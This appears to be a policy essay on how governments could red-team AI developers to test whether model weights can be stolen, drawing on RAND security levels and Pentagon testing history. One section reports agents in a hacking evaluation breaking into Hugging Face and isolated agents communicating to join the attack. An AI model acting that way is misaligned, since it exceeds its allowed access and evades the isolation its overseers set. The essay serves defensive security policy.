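The Pentagon's threat tiers rank attackers, while RAND's security levels rate defenses by the attackers they can withstand. RAND's report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights and estimates which classes of attacker could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-authored the report.

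Defending against so many routes is difficult even if each defense is good. If the invented company had a 98 percent chance of stopping an attacker on each of the 38 routes, independently of the others, it would have only a 46 percent chance of stopping an attacker who tried them all. Most attackers couldn't try every route, so the estimates for each class matter.

The report also recommends a preliminary set of safeguards for each level. A company could claim SL3 by showing that it has the safeguards on the list, much as a federal agency passes a compliance review. It would be better to have a red team as strong as a cybercrime syndicate try to steal the weights, including from an employee's account. Testers for SL5 would be hard to find, since DOT&E found in 2019 that none of its red teams could routinely work at the level of a nation-state.

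Little public information exists about how secure AI developers are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that companies' current security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some model weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A red team confined to the data center would miss those copies.

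RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) supplements the levels by applying the same approach to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation and a visitor can read them off a screen. The report lists 44 ways to obtain them and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to five classes of attacker. The framework can help a company judge its protection, but RAND calls it descriptive rather than prescriptive, so it doesn't set a level the company should reach.

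### Tests that developers arrange

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps would simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI also raised its maximum bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, called for independent tests by expert red-teamers once a model needed stronger protection against theft. The announcement and the policy describe planned tests and don't include findings.

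A hired red team can test directly whether someone could steal a company's model weights. But the company chooses the team, writes the rules of engagement and decides whether to disclose the results, so it can withhold the tests it fails. A bug bounty has the same limits as the Pentagon's bounties, and wouldn't show whether the company would notice a dishonest engineer.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei made the commitment in an essay about slowing the pace of AI development, not about theft. An embedded evaluator might notice model weights on a laptop, but would still need the company's permission to try to steal them.

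### What government institutes test

The main US body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, when it was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to CNN's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards so it can look for national security risks.

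These tests are of models, and CAISI can't use access to a model before its release to find out whether an intruder could copy it from the developer's servers. The center may also be too small to test developers' networks by attacking them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

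The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work, including testing models' hacking ability on cyber ranges. Microsoft has an agreement with it too. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's main source of security advice, has published guidance on building AI systems securely. Neither has announced a test attack on a developer's network.

The NSA would be a more natural candidate, since it already certifies the military's red teams. But its role in testing AI also centers on the models. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The NSA could use that access to test the security of classified networks. It would then be using a developer's model to attack the government's own systems, without testing the developer's systems.

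In October 2026, the NSA, CISA and others published guidance on preparing for AI-related incidents. The announcement refers to the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center" and a similarly named center at NIST. These are probably the NSA's AI Security Center and NIST's CAISI, because President Trump had ordered the executive branch a few weeks earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

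A government may have tested a developer's security without telling the public. CISA doesn't name the organizations its red team attacks, and the NSA could classify its results. But secret tests would give customers, investors and other governments no evidence about how secure the developer's model weights are.

### US orders and defense law

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026, sets up the government's program for testing models. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory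 licensing.

The order aims in part to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it doesn't direct any agency to attack-test a developer. Its requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the access that the government receives. They seem meant to keep officials from leaking a model they can access, and they don't protect the copy in the developer's own data center. The order also creates a voluntary clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate scans for software flaws, which are not attack tests.

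*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework for these tests by early August. The White House doesn't plan to publish the details, so an outsider can't check whether the framework includes any questions about the developer's own security. Critics pointed out that regulators don't approve medicines by secret methods, but Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is little to hide yet, because most knowledge of AI safety is in private companies.

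A national security memorandum signed three days after the order addresses theft more directly. It instructs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* adds that the memo also covers distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers, without access to its weights. The instruction to guard data centers might lead to an attack test, but neither article describes one.

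Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security. It also required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on current practices, gaps and any further powers the department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contracting rules and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks contractors' security. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the department must weigh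 the costs of its requirements against the benefits.

Using this section to protect frontier models has two weaknesses. First, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on July 13, 2026, before its planned start in November, so one of the ways to enforce the framework is in doubt. Second, the section applies only to the Pentagon's suppliers. When the department announced agreements in the spring of 2026 to use seven AI companies' technology on classified networks, Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over how the military could use its models. The section could therefore miss one of the developers whose weights a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal.

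### State laws and the White House accord

Several states require developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. California has since passed laws to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Confirming that only 20 engineers may open the weights is a useful check, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could log in as one of them. In October 2026 Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would include independent evaluation.

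On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

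The controls in the White House's AI accord mainly cover how models behave. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits companies to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways", a promise that followed incidents with runaway agents that year. The passages on controls don't mention theft of the weights. A company could ask its external evaluator to attempt a theft, but the accord doesn't require it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and sets no common method of testing, so if two companies did test for theft, their results might not be comparable.

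### The European Union's requests

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Under its AI Act, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats. These duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and on August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

The Commission first used that power later that month. It sent some leading developers binding requests for information about their cybersecurity and physical security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the main concern was how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside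 safety recommendations.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, gives that number for requests about copyright, so fewer companies probably had to explain their security. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the security request to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

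A company that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models, order a company to take particular measures, and fine it up to 3 percent of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. Its officials may interview employees during an investigation, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. These powers could reveal a great deal about a developer's defenses, but none of these accounts describes a power to attack the network that holds a model, as opposed to evaluating the model itself.

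| Rule or pledge | Binding on developers? | What it asks for on security | Government attack test of a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense act, section 1512 | No, it binds the Pentagon | A policy for the Pentagon's AI and a report on gaps | None apparent |
| Defense act, section 1513 | Yes, for Pentagon contractors, once in the contracting rules | Cyber and physical security standards | None apparent |
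| Executive Order 14409 | No | Protection for models shared with the government | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Safety audits | None apparent |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls and an external auditor or evaluator | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Protection of the model and its infrastructure | None apparent; the Commission can evaluate models |

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how they had changed their security practices after the year's incidents. That month, three European policy groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about computing use and evaluation results. A claim that nobody could steal a model's weights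 would be harder to verify from documents, because a company may not know the route an attacker would use.

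## What the federal record implies for state tests of AI developers

The Pentagon has faced a similar problem. It put classified data in commercial clouds, then found that it could not independently test the underlying infrastructure. Congress gave it the right to run such tests in December 2022, and the first took place about a year and a half later. The wider federal record has lessons on how to run these tests, but some of them apply poorly to AI developers.

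### Private systems the Pentagon could not test

An early example is a weapon in GAO's 2018 review that relied on its contractor's corporate network. Officials at the military service's test agency told GAO that they could not fully assess the weapon's security because parts of its networks and data were proprietary.

Commercial clouds raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. In January 2022, DOT&E recommended that the Pentagon renegotiate its cloud contracts to include independent assessments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022). Congress responded with section 1553 of the fiscal 2023 defense authorization act, which covers clouds that hold the Pentagon's classified data. An analyst quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023) expected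 compliance to take a massive effort. The passage quoted in GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* requires future contracts to permit testing, so older contracts could still lack that permission.

Permission did not lead to testing right away. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2023 chapter that both the new law and the department's main cloud contracts required realistic red-team assessments, but that limited access had so far prevented them. Meanwhile, *National Security Agency plans to test out security of zero trust* (Reilly, 2023) reported that NSA hackers planned to attack the "zero trust" systems of the four companies holding those contracts (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle). GovCIO Media's *Companies Awarded JWCC Contract are ‘Receptive’ to Red Teaming Their Side* describes those attacks as an experiment that the contracts did not require.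 DOT&E may have meant a different kind of test, aimed at the infrastructure itself.

The first test under section 1553 took place between April and June 2024. According to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)-Related Enterprise Information Technology Initiatives*, the Joint Interoperability Test Command attacked the cloud that runs Microsoft's Office 365 on the Pentagon's secret network. DOT&E approved the plan, watched the test and put the results in a classified report, so the public can't tell how far the testers got into Microsoft's infrastructure. In August 2025 the same command tested another part of the Office 365 service, but DOT&E didn't have enough staff to observe.

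A government that buys a developer's models could copy the contract clause and require the developer to permit test attacks as a condition of the sale. It would have to word the clause carefully, because Section 1553 applies where the Pentagon's own data is held. The same wording applied to AI would cover the copy of a model on a classified network but could miss the original weights in the developer's data center, which a thief might find easier to reach.

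### Consent and liability

A government that isn't a customer needs either the developer's consent to run a test or a law that lets it test without consent. CISA's red team tests infrastructure operators only when they ask. If AI developers had the same choice, the ones with the weakest security would have the most reason to refuse.

The developer's consent may not be enough for a test. A company that rents its data center can't authorize an attack on its landlord's equipment, which may also serve other customers. Every owner would have to sign the rules of engagement.

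Before a state tests an AI developer's systems, a contract or statute would have to settle who pays for accidents and explicitly authorize the testers. In the tests that GAO reviewed, simple scans made parts of some weapons shut down. A similar accident at an AI developer could interrupt a long training run or expose customers' conversations. The federal record offers little guidance on who should pay, because the government was mostly risking its own property. The Pentagon's promise not to prosecute outside researchers would also be too weak a model for authorizing testers, since it doesn't stop a private company from suing.

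### What to attack, and for how long

The evidence most strongly supports testing the inside of a network as well as its perimeter, since red teams got far into military commands and a large infrastructure operator that had good outer defenses. A developer whose testers attack only its public websites could get a clean report even if any engineer's account gives access to its model weights.

This lesson probably applies even more to AI developers than to military commands, because researchers need access to the models they run and modify. That access also makes test results harder to interpret. If a researcher's job requires a full copy of the weights, a team that reads them through the researcher's account has shown only that the account has the access it was meant to have. The test should measure whether the team can take the weights out of the company.

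Government tests should also record whether defenders notice the intrusion. The civilian agency that CISA attacked in 2023 failed to uncover the operation in five months, a fact that a record of the break-in alone would have left out. A headquarters that finds an intruder late may still save its mission, but a developer can't get back model weights that a thief has already copied. Tests involving model weights should therefore compare how long defenders take to detect an intruder with how long the copying takes.

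If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief needs about 22 hours to send them out at 100 megabits per second, and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A company that noticed within a day would be doing far better than the civilian agency, but would still be too late to stop the theft. Late detection is more useful against sabotage, because a company that learns someone altered its training data can withdraw the model and retrain it.

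Long tests find flaws that short ones miss, but an AI developer's systems may change a lot in six months. If the company moves to a new data center in the fourth month, some of the red team's early findings will be about machines the company no longer uses. A real attacker would have to cope with the move too, but might benefit from the confusion. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the fiscal 2024 annual report recommends testing changing systems throughout their lives. A developer could follow one long covert test with short checks after each major change.

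### The developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the incident in August. METR found that many agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and joined the attack.

Those agents attacked another company, but developers also use agents on their own networks to write code and run experiments. Such an agent starts with access that an outside hacker would have to steal. The closest parallel in the federal record is a service account, which a program uses to log in.

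A red team could take over an agent's account at a developer and see what the account can reach. That would show what the agent's permissions allow, but not whether a model would ever try to misuse them. It would also overstate how well the defenders would respond to hundreds of agents, which can issue commands faster than people can type them. To measure the response at that speed, testers would need to run real agents with orders to attack. After July, they should probably do this on a copy of the network with no route to the internet.

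### Repairs, threat tiers and publication

Since military commands usually improved between DOT&E's visits, a government that tests a developer should also come back and try the same attack. A commander's superiors can order repairs, but a private company may decide that a repair would slow its research too much, and a government without regulatory power over the company could only ask again.

Testers also need to specify the level of attacker each test simulates, and could use RAND's security levels to do so. Because the Pentagon's red teams have lagged behind nation-state attackers, a government could test with some confidence whether a developer can stop criminals, but would have trouble testing whether it can stop the best foreign intelligence services.

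Publishing comparable results is the hardest lesson to apply. DOT&E could report how many military commands red teams had compromised and not embarrass any one of them, but there are far fewer frontier developers. If a government tests six and announces that one failed, the other five have every reason to say they passed, and the public will soon know which one failed. The government might as well name the companies, but only after each has had time for repairs and a retest.

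### A test of an invented developer

Suppose Larkmoor, an invented company, keeps the one-terabyte weights of its newest model in a rented data center. It agrees to a government test of its security at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), the level that should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Larkmoor and the data center's owner both sign the rules of engagement. Five people at Larkmoor know about the test.

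The red team's objective is to copy out a decoy file of random numbers that is the same size as the weights and stored next to them with the same protections. Taking the real weights would create another copy for someone to steal. The team may send deceptive e-mails to employees at work, but it may not touch customers' data or interrupt training.

The test lasts six months and includes three attempts, each by a separate group. The first group starts from the internet with no help. The second is given a junior engineer's account, and the third is given the account of an AI agent that writes code. These accounts are "white cards", meaning access that testers receive without having to break in. The groups don't share what they learn, so the help given to one doesn't improve another's results.

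| Starting point | How far the group got | When Larkmoor noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Took over a recruiter's account in week 7; never reached the decoy | Not during the test |
| Junior engineer's account | Began copying the decoy on day 9 and finished in 22 hours | 30 hours after the copying began |
| AI agent's account | Could not open the store that holds the weights | After 20 minutes |

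The second attempt shows that Larkmoor does not meet SL3, because an insider with a syndicate's skills could take the weights before anyone responded. A more capable attacker with the same account could presumably do it too. The result doesn't show how likely an outsider is to obtain an engineer's account.

The failed attempt from the internet is much less informative. The group held the recruiter's account for more than four months without anyone noticing, and a real attacker could have kept going. One failure is also very weak statistical evidence, because by the method used earlier for small samples, it is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95 percent. The agent's failure is encouraging, but Larkmoor may give its agents more access next month.

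Larkmoor then limits outgoing traffic from the store to 10 megabits per second, which increases the copying time to about nine days. Sixty days later, the group with the engineer's account tries again. Larkmoor again notices after 30 hours and cuts the connection four hours later, when the group has copied about 15 percent of the file.

The government can now say that the repair stopped this attack. It can't say that Larkmoor meets SL3, because the groups tried only a few of the 38 routes to model weights that RAND lists. Even if all three original attempts had failed, the government could fairly have concluded only that testers at this level, with this much help, did not get the decoy in six months.

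A useful public notice would fit on one page. It would give the date, the threat tier and the three starting points. For each starting point, it would report whether the group reached the decoy, how long it took, when the company noticed, and what happened at the retest. It would leave out the route the group took. If every developer used the same headings, readers could compare the notices.

### Objections

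Governments may not have enough testers. Testing six developers for six months each every year would take 36 team-months, or three red teams working full time, and only eight certified teams took part in DOT&E's work in fiscal 2019. Part of the problem is pay. GAO's 2018 review cites a RAND study that put pay for top specialists above $200,000 to $250,000 a year, well beyond what the Pentagon could offer. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E named Google and Amazon as competitors for the software experts it needs, so a government might have to outbid the developers it tests. Congress has required a plan for the Pentagon's red teams and told DOT&E to evaluate progress on it every year from 2025 through 2031, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507*. Until there are more testers, a government could test each developer every two or three years and retest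 only the attack routes that worked.

The findings could also leak. A red team's full report on a developer would be close to a set of directions for stealing its weights, and governments lose sensitive files too, as in the OPM breach. The government could leave the detailed report with the developer and keep only what it needs for the retest.

Too much secrecy can also keep designers from learning about known flaws. Pentagon officials who assessed weapons' vulnerabilities told GAO they were not allowed to share specific flaws with other programs. Some experts said flawed designs could turn up again in new weapons because the designers had never heard about the problem. AI developers that use similar cloud services could repeat one another's mistakes in the same way. A government could warn all of them about a type of flaw without saying where it found it, although with so few companies,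 some would guess the source.

Critics could also fairly say that a passed test would give false assurance, because the company would want to advertise it and few customers would read the conditions. DOT&E has warned that gentle exercises gave troops false confidence, and a gentle test of a developer could do the same to the public. An expiry date on results would help, and so would requiring companies to state the threat tier and starting points whenever they quote a result. The risk would remain, but without such tests the public has to rely mostly on companies' own descriptions of their security.

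Private firms could do much of the testing. They can pay their testers more than a government can, and a developer with foreign customers may prefer them to an intelligence agency. A government could choose the team, set the rules and decide what to disclose, as developers now do for themselves. It could first certify the firms, as NSA certifies the military's teams. DOT&E has roughly this role, overseeing attacks that others carry out.

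That arrangement seems the most practical place to start because it needs far fewer government hackers. It still needs officials who understand the tests well enough to object to a weak one, and it needs enough of them to avoid what happened at the cloud test in August 2025, when DOT&E had nobody to send.
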